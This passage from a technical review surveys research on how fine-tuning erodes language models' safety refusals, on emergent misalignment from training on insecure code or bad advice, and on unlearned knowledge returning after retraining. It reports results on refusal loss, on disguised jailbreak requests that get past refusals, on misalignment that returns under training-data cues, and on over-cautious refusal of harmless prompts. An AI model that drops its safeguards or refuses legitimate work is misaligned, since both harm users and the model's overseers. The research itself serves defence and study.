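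OpenLLaMA's pretraining data are public, so Lin and colleagues could also test replay. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data, but replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension. They suggest that the replayed text, about 400 million tokens or 0.03 per cent of the pretraining corpus, hardly covered some abilities.

Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. Lin and colleagues propose that these layers hold basic features, such as word meanings, that both kinds of task use. They then gave each of three blocks of layers its own averaging ratio. On Zephyr-7B-β, a preference-trained model with seven billion parameters, this produced small gains in both reading comprehension, from 37.5 to 38.9, and the win rate against GPT-4, from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent.

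A more recent experiment shows that protecting safety behaviour during a later fine-tune can worsen a model's performance on harmless prompts. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions. One of their methods, A-GEM, allows only updates that, to a first approximation, do not raise the loss on a stored set of safety examples. It reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent. But the model's score on complex, harmless prompts fell from 80.5 to 67.6 per cent, which suggests that it had become too cautious or less capable.

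### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The 16 per cent in that comparison came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions. Kim and colleagues tested the model on 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as safe if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusals. They also measured general usefulness with MT-Bench, in which another model scores answers from 1 to 10. They repeated the experiment with Alpaca:

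| Method | Harmful requests answered, Dolly (%) | MT-Bench, Dolly | Harmful requests answered, Alpaca (%) | MT-Bench, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0 | 4.46 | 18.5 | 4.98 |
| Tuned training settings | 4.6 | 4.89 | 8.1 | 4.67 |
| L2 penalty | 14.4 | 3.81 | 18.5 | 4.13 |
| Replay of safety examples | 4.8 | 4.30 | 9.8 | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 | 3.81 | 2.3 | 4.16 |
| Moving average of the weights | 2.7 | 4.33 | 3.1 | 5.38 |

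Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update, without adding a penalty or safety data. Smaller learning rates and larger batches preserved more refusals, even when the model trained for more epochs to make up for slower learning. On Dolly, this tuning protected refusals about as well as replaying safety examples did.

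The L2 penalty barely helped. On Dolly it prevented harmful answers to only 8 of the 520 requests, and it lowered the MT-Bench score. But Kim and colleagues do not give its strength or say exactly which weights it was anchored to, so the result doesn't rule out that a well-tuned L2-SP penalty would help. They also found that runs ending further from the original weights tended to answer more harmful requests, so a penalty that kept the weights closer to the originals might have done better.

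In another test, they added random noise to the weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the refusals disappeared while the MT-Bench score declined slowly, so refusals seem more fragile than general usefulness. Random drift probably doesn't remove them in a short fine-tune, though. At the usual learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a random walk would need about 40,000 steps to spread that far, and one pass over Dolly takes about 900 steps at a batch size of 16. If the new data kept moving the weights in the same direction, they could cover that distance in 200 steps.

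The moving average has a puzzling formula. After each step, it updates a second set of weights by

θ_avg ← mθ_avg + (1 − m)θ

Kim and colleagues credit their averaging method with retaining safety knowledge from the original weights. But their best result used m = 0.25, at which the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. The average would be almost the same as the latest weights. Their code may do something different from the formula, or the benefit may have another cause. A simpler test supports averaging more clearly. Merging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones also reduced harmful answers, while general usefulness stayed fairly steady.

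The damage varied greatly between models and datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B answered 63 per cent of the harmful requests and Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answered 49 per cent. With tuned settings, they answered 13 and 18 per cent. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the requests after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a dataset of worked explanations, and only one after 50,000. ORCA resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than Dolly and Alpaca did, but Kim and colleagues considered the resemblance too weak to explain the difference.

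### Protecting the first few tokens

The opening words of an answer usually determine whether the model refuses or helps. For example, a model that starts with "I cannot" will normally go on to refuse. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes work that builds on this by Qi and others, who found that safety training acts mainly on the first few output tokens and that fine-tuning weakens safety mostly by changing those same tokens.

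A KL penalty that treats every token equally is a poor fit for this. In a 200-token answer, the first five tokens contribute only 2.5 per cent of the positions in the average. A penalty strong enough to hold them in place would also restrict the other 195, where most of the new task lies. Qi and others therefore made the restriction depend on the position t. Their loss for each token is

−(2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log ρ), where ρ = p_θ(yₜ) / p_θ0(yₜ)

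Here σ is the logistic function, and ρ is how many times more likely the model now makes the training token than the original model did. Differentiating shows what the loss does. It multiplies the token's ordinary gradient by

2 / (1 + ρ^βₜ)

This factor equals 1 at the start of training, when ρ = 1. Once a token has become three times more likely, the factor is 0.2 if βₜ = 2 but still 0.94 if βₜ = 0.1. Using large values of βₜ for the opening tokens and small ones afterwards therefore keeps the opening close to the original while letting the rest of the answer change. The loss only stops pushing a token's probability up and never pulls it back down, much like bounded suppression in the grammar experiments.

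Goel and colleagues tested this constraint on five models, which they fine-tuned with harmless GSM8K mathematics problems. They measured safety with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions, using another language model as the judge. They also tested their own adaptive penalty:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy before | After ordinary | After token-wise | After adaptive | Harmful answers, ordinary (%) | Token-wise (%) | Adaptive (%) |
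|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 69.6 | 29.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6 | 62.8 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2 | 74.1 | 79.3 | 78.5 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

The token-wise constraint worked well on the two Llama models but much less well on the others, and Qwen2.5-3B became less safe with it. So the first few tokens may matter more in some models than in others.

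Both methods gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on all five models, but ordinary fine-tuning made four of those models worse at the task they were being trained on. For those four, any method that kept the model closer to its starting point would have improved both columns of results. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can learn something new under these constraints.

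The adaptive method changes the strength of a KL penalty from batch to batch. Its loss is

(1 − β) × (ordinary loss) + β × (KL penalty), with β = 0.1 + 0.8s

where s is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how harmful the current batch is. The estimate comes either from another language model or from a linear classifier on the original model's activations. On mathematics problems s should be close to zero, which leaves a weak, nearly constant KL penalty. When all the training data were harmful, a fixed β of 0.9 did as well as the adaptive version on two three-billion-parameter models: 9.3 and 6.7 per cent harmful answers, compared with 9.1 and 6.7.

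Adapting the penalty should matter most when the data mixes harmless examples, which need a weak penalty, with harmful ones, which need a strong penalty. Goel and colleagues added between 1 and 9 per cent harmful examples to Alpaca. Models then gave harmful answers to at least 63 per cent of the test instructions after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 3 to 12 per cent with the token-wise constraint and 1 to 9 per cent with the adaptive penalty. Comparing the adaptive penalty with a fixed KL penalty would have been more informative. The paper defines the KL divergence in one direction in its main text and in the other in an appendix, so we can't tell from it which direction protects refusals better.

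Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Goel and colleagues tested the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on HEx-PHI three times and found that 3.4, 4.1 and 17.0 per cent of its answers were harmful. The 17.0 per cent figure comes from a test on 150 of the 300 instructions.

### What a refusal rate measures

A model cannot learn the content of harmful answers from a mathematics dataset. If it starts giving such answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K, it learned that content in pretraining and kept it through both safety training and the later fine-tuning. A falling refusal rate can therefore mean that the model's learned tendency to refuse has weakened while its knowledge of the answers is intact. A high refusal rate is also poor evidence about that knowledge, because a model can refuse whether or not it knows the answer.

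A model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning may still recognise them as harmful. As with the deleted grammar rules, fine-tuning may have changed the output but left the representation in place. Goel and colleagues' linear classifier used the original model's activations from before it had written any tokens. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the classifier scored the harmful one higher more than 90 per cent of the time. Running it on the fine-tuned models would show whether they still separate the two kinds of prompt in the same way.

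The result also depends on the wording of the requests. After ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 16 per cent of Kim and colleagues' direct requests, but 57.5 per cent of those in WildJailbreak, which disguises its requests. With tuned settings, the figures fell to 4.6 and 48.9 per cent, so most of the improvement was in refusals of plainly worded requests.

Phrase-matching also introduces errors. Kim and colleagues' list of safe phrases includes "illegal" and even "Hello!", so a harmful answer that carries a warning or opens with a greeting counts as safe, while meaningless text counts as harmful. They also had a language model rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. On Dolly, the average was 1.59 after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.34 with tuned settings and 1.02 with the moving average, the same order as phrase-matching gave.

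### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Besides weakening refusals, some narrow fine-tuning makes models behave harmfully outside the task they were trained on. In 2025, Betley and others trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to everyday questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether regularisation during training can prevent it.

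One study used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Another language model then judged the answers to 24 general prompts and to held-out questions from the same domain as the training data.

The control runs suggest that forgetting safety training, as the model does with Dolly, explains only a small part of the misalignment. Training on correct code raised the rate of misaligned general answers from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for insecure code. Training on good legal, medical and security advice raised it to at most 0.3 per cent, while the harmful versions raised it to between 20 and 26 per cent.

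Kaczér and colleagues compared these defences:

- A KL penalty with λ = 0.1, which they computed on the fine-tuning data with the original model as the reference.
- A feature-distance penalty (LDIFS) on the squared change in the model's internal activations.
- Ordinary instruction data, which they mixed in at 5 per cent, chosen either at random or by a selection rule.
- Preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
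- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, so that the harmful answers fit the prompt.

A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service also needs customers' legitimate training to work. The researchers therefore included two harmless tasks. One was algebra in which the operators had exchanged meanings, and the other was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The first three columns below are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the algebra column averages the three versions with changed operators. All are percentages:

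| Defence | Misaligned general answers | Incoherent general answers | Narrow behaviour learned | Changed algebra | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Random instruction data | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected instruction data | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
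| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 |

The KL penalty removed 92 per cent of the broad misalignment, although it was applied only to the narrow training data. It also removed nearly half of the narrow behaviour, so part of its success probably comes from the model learning less. Mixing in selected instruction data reduced broad misalignment slightly more, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour in full. For the same amount of narrow learning, mixing in data was clearly the better method.

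The algebra results show that an output prior does harm when the task conflicts with what the model already knows. With the KL penalty, the model did no better on the changed operators after training than before. On ordinary algebra, which involves no such conflict, it scored 48 per cent with the penalty and 37 per cent without it. Faroese was also new to the model, but the answers were in the passages, so that task may have conflicted less with the model's existing predictions.

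A complete failure is still surprising at λ = 0.1. If the penalty is KL(p_θ0 ‖ p_θ), the loss should be lowest when the model gives the new answer about 91 per cent of the probability. The failure may have occurred because the penalty uses the opposite KL direction, because the code sums it over tokens in a way that strengthens it, or because training stopped too soon. Kaplan and colleagues' models learned most of their new facts at λ = 1, but their reference model had already learned the format of the task.

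The feature-distance penalty changed neither the broad misalignment nor the learning of the narrow behaviour. At the chosen strength, it seems to have had almost no effect on training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether holding the activations in place could work.

To select instruction data, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained misaligned models on the other three domains. They then scored each candidate example by

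s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where each L is the average loss on the example's answer, and ε stops a few very small losses from dominating. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model finds much more natural than the misaligned ones do. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered these out.

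In Bayesian terms, this method changes the likelihood but not the prior. A dataset of bad medical advice is consistent with both a model that gives bad advice only about medicine and a model that behaves badly everywhere, and training may produce the second. The second model assigns low probability to the selected examples, so adding them provides evidence against it that the narrow dataset lacks.

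The defences performed differently in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 66 per cent to 91 per cent without a defence, 88 per cent with a KL penalty, and 91 to 94 per cent with instruction data mixed in. Accuracy fell to 38 per cent with strong preventive steering. These figures are averages over three seeds, whereas those in the table come from single runs. On the harmful datasets, a 32-billion-parameter model gave similar results to the 7-billion one, except that inoculation prompting worked better.

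Low misalignment scores on general questions may also overstate how well a defence has worked. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that broad misalignment returns after a little further training without the KL penalty. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines other remedies, including inoculation prompts and later training on harmless data. The treated models behaved well on standard questions but showed broad misbehaviour again when prompts contained cues from the original training data.

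## Evidence from unlearning

Unlearning removes chosen knowledge, such as private records or hazardous information, from a trained model and keeps the rest. Researchers divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the forget set. Researchers can retrain a small model from scratch on the retain set and use the result as a reference, but retraining a large model costs too much, so they modify the existing one instead.

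### What the anchor protects

The pretrained weights θ0 encode both the wanted and the unwanted knowledge. L2-SP penalises any movement away from θ0, so it protects both. In Bayesian terms, θ0 is the centre of a posterior already conditioned on the forget set, so a prior centred there retains the influence of the unwanted data.

A typical unlearning objective balances two terms:

α · L_retain + (1 − α) · L_forget

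Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use this form to stop a model from writing toxic text. Their retain term is a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on harmless text. For the forget term, they train a small classifier to distinguish the model's internal states on toxic text from those on harmless text, and train the model to make the classifier fail. The original model already minimises the loss when α = 1, so training changes nothing, while setting α = 0 removes the penalty that protects the model's behaviour on harmless text.

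A KL penalty on harmless text is a better choice for unlearning than L2-SP because it doesn't directly preserve the model's behaviour on toxic text. But many weight settings keep this penalty low, including some very close to θ0 in which a small change hides the unwanted ability without removing it. The "wrapper" in the letter-counting experiments was a change of this kind. If the forget term depends only on outputs, the objective can't distinguish between hiding an ability and removing it.

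### Why training on the retain set is not enough

The simplest approach drops the forget term and keeps training on the retain set, in the hope that the model will forget the rest. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, show why this fails in linear regression with more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights w then fit the data perfectly, and each kind of training picks a different one:

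- Original training picks the smallest w that fits all the data.
- Fine-tuning picks the w closest to the original weights that fits the retain set.
- Retraining picks the smallest w that fits the retain set.

The original weights already fit the retain set, so they are the closest solution. Fine-tuning therefore leaves them unchanged, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero.

Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The example to retain has inputs (1, 0) and answer 2, and the example to forget has inputs (0, 1) and answer 3. Training on both gives w = (2, 3). Fine-tuning on the retained example does not change these weights, whereas retraining from scratch on that example alone gives (2, 0), which predicts 0 for the forgotten example. The result is similar when the examples share features. If the retained inputs are (1, 1), the original training gives (−1, 3), and fine-tuning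 again does not change the weights. Retraining gives (1, 1), which predicts 1 for the forgotten example.

In the first case, w₂ is an unused direction. L2-SP and EWC preserve it, while weight decay shrinks it to zero. This shrinkage made weight decay the worst choice for retention, but here it gives the same result as retraining.

An earlier paper, *SIFU* (2022), had already used linear regression to show that no amount of fine-tuning leads to the retrained model. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, extend the point to any model that fits all its training data perfectly. The gradient is then zero on both sets, so an update built from those gradients does nothing, even one that tries to raise the loss on the forget set. They therefore define the goal of unlearning with a regulariser R:

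minimise R(θ) among all θ that minimise the loss on the retain set

Whether the model forgets anything depends on the regulariser R. If R is the size of the weights, the solution contains no information about the forget set, but if R were the distance from the starting weights θ0, the solution would be θ0 and the model would forget nothing.

Block and colleagues' algorithm shrinks the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the model's outputs on retained examples unchanged. Per-unit projection used a similar restriction to protect old abilities in OPT-1.3b. Because the approximation fails far from the original weights θ0, Block and colleagues also penalise the size of the change, which pulls the weights back toward θ0.

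Ding and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retraining in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 categories). The table gives the share of forget-set images that each model got wrong:

| Forget set | Retrained (%) | Fine-tuned on the retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random images | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one whole class | 100 | 8.4 |
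| CIFAR-100, random images | 24.8 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, one whole class | 100 | 12.0 |

Fine-tuning on a retain set that the model already fit left nearly all of its capabilities in place, because there were almost no errors to correct. The narrow fine-tuning data that caused catastrophic forgetting in earlier sections contains examples that the model predicts badly, and correcting those errors changes weights that old abilities also use.

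### Forgotten images that come back

Low accuracy on the forget set does not prove that a method has removed anything. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ResNet-18 with a relearning test. The further training in this test could leave out the forget set entirely, whereas relearning the deleted grammar rules had required training on those rules again.

The researchers trained the network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 300 epochs, then tried to make it unlearn 500 of them. These were either a tenth of the "airplane" class or a mix from all ten classes. Each unlearning method ran for 100 epochs. For the relearning test, the researchers trained the model for ten more epochs on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten images, and measured accuracy on the other forgotten images. They ran the same test on a network retrained from scratch without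 the 500 images.

The usefulness of a relearning test depends heavily on which images are in the forget set. A typical airplane looks like many others, so the retrained network recognises it without having seen it. When Siddiqui and colleagues chose typical images for the forget set, the retrained network's accuracy on them was essentially perfect, so nothing could be learned from relearning. Random images gave almost the same result because most are typical. The researchers therefore concentrated on atypical images, which a network gets right mainly by memorising them. They identified these using published scores for how consistently networks classify an image left out of their training data.

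On atypical airplanes, the retrained network scored just under 50 per cent. Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked. After further training on the retain set alone, the unlearned networks' accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent, while the retrained network's stayed at about 50. The extra training included none of the forgotten images, so the information must have survived in the unlearned networks' weights.

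The methods that failed this way included:

- SCRUB, which pushes the outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.
- Circuit Breakers, which does something similar to the internal representations.
- Random relabelling, which trains on wrong labels for the forget set.

None of these requires the weights to move far. Training on the retain set may move the weights back towards θ0 because θ0 was already a good solution for that set. In one check on SCRUB, recovery was weaker when the researchers replaced the retain set with test images the network had never trained on, which fits this explanation.

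### Weight decay, L1 and pushing away from θ0

Two of the older methods resisted recovery better. Both fine-tune on the retain set while pulling the weights toward zero, one with weight decay (λ = 0.001) and the other with an L1 penalty, λΣ|θᵢ|, which corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. In the quadratic model with λ = 0.1, L1 removes a weakly supported weight completely, while weight decay leaves 0.09 of it. Fine-tuning without a regulariser failed to unlearn the images, as the linear theory predicts.

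It is surprising that such weak weight decay had any effect. The unlearning runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and 100 epochs is about 39,000 steps at the batch size used in pretraining. Over that many steps, decoupled weight decay would shrink an unused weight by at most 0.04 per cent. The researchers used Adam for pretraining. If they also used it for unlearning, with the penalty in the loss, Adam's rescaling of the gradient would explain the effect, as it probably did for the small L2-SP penalty in OPT-1.3b. A weight that the retain set hardly uses could then move by 0.2 to 0.4 over the run, which is probably enough to erase most weights in this network.

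Siddiqui and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights. The methods whose forgotten images came back had moved them only a little, while weight decay and L1 had moved them further. The team also mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. Accuracy collapsed partway between the two for the retrained network and for the networks unlearned with weight decay or L1. It did not collapse for SCRUB, so SCRUB's solution was still connected to the original one.

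They designed three new methods to increase this separation. All of them train on the retain set:

- Weight Distortion first adds random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, to every weight.
- Weight Dist Reg subtracts a multiple of the distance from θ0 from the loss, which rewards the model for moving away.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights.

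Weight Dist Reg is a version of L2-SP with its sign reversed:

L_retain(θ) − λ‖θ − θ0‖

Rewarding distance from the starting weights θ0 does not correspond to a proper prior, because exp(λ‖θ − θ0‖) grows without limit and can't integrate to one. In a single direction where the retain-set loss has curvature h, the total loss is lowest at a distance λ/h from θ0. The weights therefore move furthest in the directions that the retain set constrains least. These include directions that only the forget set used, but also directions that support wanted abilities the retain set doesn't cover.

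Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted recovery much better than the older methods. CBFT created the largest drop between the two networks but moved the weights less, and it was less effective on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that how far the weights move predicts resistance to recovery better than the size of the drop does.

The methods that resisted recovery best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. One of them, Weight Dist Reg, stopped resisting recovery when the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many parameters. The appendix reporting this result also lists Weight Dist Reg among the robust methods, possibly by mistake for Weight Distortion.

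A more basic weakness of distance as an explanation is that these networks use normalisation, so some large changes in the weights don't affect the outputs. A large distance may simply mean that training has reached a different solution.

### Combining decay with noise

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, combine weight decay with noise. At each step they mix in a small share of new random weights:

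θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_random − η∇L_retain(θ)

Here α is slightly below 1. Without the gradient term, the network would gradually turn into an untrained one. They tested this on ResNet50 with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, after choosing half the training images at random as the forget set:

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images (%) | Accuracy on test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 42.9 | 49.5 |
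| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| With decay and noise | 48.3 | 49.4 |

Decay and noise closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy on forgotten images. Test accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with plain fine-tuning, but it matched that of the retrained network, which had also learned from half the images. The original network may have gained the lost accuracy from the forgotten images.

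Tran and Woo also measured "relearning convergence delay", which adds up the model's remaining error over the steps of training on the forget set. A higher value means slower relearning. Decay and noise gave high values on the classifiers but lowered the delay on an image generator, from 538 to 524 with one unlearning method and from 530 to 525 with another. Tran and Woo attribute this difference to the use of Adam instead of gradient descent in the image generator test.

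Such figures are hard to interpret without comparison to a model that never had the knowledge. *Lost but not erased* (2026) provides this comparison for speech models that had learned one language and then switched to another. These models relearned the first language in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than models never trained on it, so the old language had left a real but small trace.

### Which weights move

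Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that it matters less how far the weights move than which weights move. Their score, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), rates an unlearned model without retraining it. It starts from how strongly each input channel j of a layer responds to the forget set (xⱼᶠ) and to the retain set (xⱼʳ). Each weight Wᵢⱼ then gets two importance values:

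Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼᶠ / xⱼʳ

Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼʳ / xⱼᶠ

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero, and F here is not the Fisher information.) If D contains the squared change in every weight, the score is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern, whatever their overall size. Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as strong on the forget set as on the retain set, and the second's is four times as strong on the retain set. Then F = (4, 0.25) and R = (0.25, 4). Changing only the first weight gives a score of 0.94. Changing both equally gives 0, although the weights have moved further.

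Chen and colleagues use the gradient to explain why an edit can survive later training. In a linear layer, the gradient for Wᵢⱼ is proportional to the input xⱼ. If xⱼ is zero throughout the retain set, later training on that set can't change the channel's weights, so an edit to them survives. The same mechanism preserves unused directions in a narrow fine-tune, but here it preserves a deletion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument weakens when training includes the forget set, which activates those channels again. Adam's rescaling also weakens it, so weights whose inputs are small but nonzero may not stay protected for long.

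They also built an unlearning method on this principle. Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP) sets about 3 per cent of the weights in the feed-forward blocks to zero, choosing large weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They tested it with Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles. Because the authors are invented, a model trained only on the profiles outside the forget set provides a clean reference.

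They measured memory by extraction strength, which is the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly after seeing the beginning. It is 1 if the model needs none of the answer and 0 if it can't complete any of it. Each relearning test trained the model for one epoch. The results for the smaller model, averaged over forget sets of 1, 5 and 10 per cent of the profiles, were:

| Method | Distance from original | Extraction strength after unlearning | Rise after training on retain set | Rise after training on both sets | Utility |
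|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 3.0 | 0.064 | −0.001 | 0.007 | 0.596 |
| GradDiff | 0.6 | 0.123 | 0.134 | 0.318 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.089 | 0.205 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.307 | 0.637 | 0.561 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.113 | 0.486 |
| FRP, main setting | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.384 |
| FRP, milder setting | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.034 | 0.102 | 0.494 |

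GradDiff, NPO and RMU change nearly every weight slightly. GradDiff and NPO make the answers to be forgotten less likely, while RMU scrambles the internal states that lead to them. Selective Pruning, an older method, removes whole neurons.

The retrained reference is strong evidence against distance as the explanation. It is about 3 units from the original model, far closer than the models produced by either pruning method, yet almost nothing returns. A test with random noise in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is further evidence against distance. The noise moved the weights nearly as far as FRP did, but accuracy on a cybersecurity knowledge test fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent, compared with 42.9 after FRP. The noise had removed very little, so later training had little to restore.

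### How well the score predicts recovery

Chen and colleagues report rank correlations between each predictor and the rise in extraction strength after training on both sets. A correlation of −1 would mean that the models with the highest scores always recovered least. The 30 checkpoints come from five methods, three forget sets and two model sizes:

| Checkpoints | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
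| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, without FRP | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The second row matters more, because FRP selects weights by nearly the same rule that FRAG rewards. But the sample is small, and its 24 checkpoints are far from independent because they come from only four methods. Selective Pruning scores at least ten times as high as the other three, whose scores are all close to zero. The paper acknowledges that FRAG separates selective edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones.

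Recalculating the correlations from the scores in the paper's appendix reproduces the −0.10 for distance but gives about −0.27 for FRAG, instead of −0.74. Rounding creates some ties among the scores, but no way of breaking them produces a correlation stronger than −0.4. The tables may combine two versions of the score, since the main table gives FRP an average of 3.16 per cent on the smaller model and the appendix scores average 2.49. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the claim that FRAG predicts recovery is much less secure than the evidence against distance as a predictor.

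Direct comparisons between methods don't depend on the score. At nearly equal distances (120 and 123), extraction strength rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning and by 0.049 after FRP, so the choice of weights seems to matter. But FRP also left the model with lower utility, a combined measure of how well the model still handles retained material (0.366, compared with 0.499 after Selective Pruning), so some of FRP's advantage may come from greater general damage. At its milder setting, FRP had about the same utility as Selective Pruning, and the rises in extraction strength were much closer, at 0.102 and 0.113.

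In the 14-billion-parameter model, FRP also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent, while RMU lowered it only to 78.2. After training on retained data, accuracy on the cybersecurity test rose from 47.9 to 55.2 per cent with RMU and fell slightly, from 42.9 to 41.7, with FRP.

Replacing FRAG's importance values with Fisher information reversed the reported correlation on the smaller model, to +0.57. If that result holds, the estimates that EWC uses to protect abilities would be poor predictors of which deletions will last. The result is based on 15 checkpoints, and the doubts about the main correlations apply to it too.

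### From image classifiers to language models

The main result from the classifiers carries over. Training on retained data alone brought back much of what RMU appeared to have removed from the smaller Llama model, while the reference stayed the same. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also finds signs of suppression in the model's internal states. Unlearning did not return these states to their condition before fine-tuning. It left the general changes in place and suppressed the specific knowledge by distorting the model's outputs.

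Longer training on TOFU shows that FRP also leaves traces of the forgotten knowledge. After ten epochs on both sets, with a forget set of 10 per cent, extraction strength reached 0.365 in the reference model, which was learning the forgotten profiles for the first time. It reached 0.752 after FRP, 0.820 after NPO and 0.999 after RMU. The knowledge returned more slowly after FRP than after NPO or RMU, but the FRP model still regained far more than the reference model learned.

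Neither of the weight-space measures used on classifiers worked well on language models. Besides the problems with distance, Chen and colleagues found no rise in loss between the original and unlearned weights for any of 42 language-model checkpoints from GradDiff, NPO, RMU and FRP, so the rise in loss could not be used to rank the checkpoints.

The target of unlearning is also less clear in a language model. Siddiqui and colleagues chose image classifiers partly because they knew exactly which images to forget and could retrain a reference model without them. No such list exists for hazardous knowledge, and a model may be able to work out a removed fact from related facts it was meant to keep. Even if someone listed the relevant documents, a model retrained without them might still answer some of the questions, just as the retrained classifier still recognised typical airplanes.

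For weight decay and other methods that move the model away from θ0, the largest difference between the CIFAR-10 experiments and language models is what the retain set covers. For CIFAR-10, the retain set contained the other 49,500 training images, so nearly every wanted ability had data to support it. A language model's retain set is usually a tiny sample of what the model learned in pretraining. Weight decay applied for long enough to erase what the model learned from the forget set would also weaken the many abilities that neither set covers.

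## Tests of whether survival can be predicted

A list of the facts and skills a model will lose in fine-tuning is useful to a developer only if it is available before training starts and is more accurate than simple guesses. One simple guess is that the model will lose the answers it was least confident in, since Kaplan and colleagues found that partly known facts degraded more than well-known ones. Another is that it will lose the same things it lost in earlier fine-tuning runs.

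Plain accuracy is a bad way to score such a list. If a model forgets 5 items in 100, someone who predicts that it will forget nothing is right 95 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore use the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of listed items that the model really forgets, and the recall R is the share of forgotten items that appear on the list. A list of ten items that catches four of the five has P = 0.4, R = 0.8 and F1 = 0.53.

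### Predicting the total

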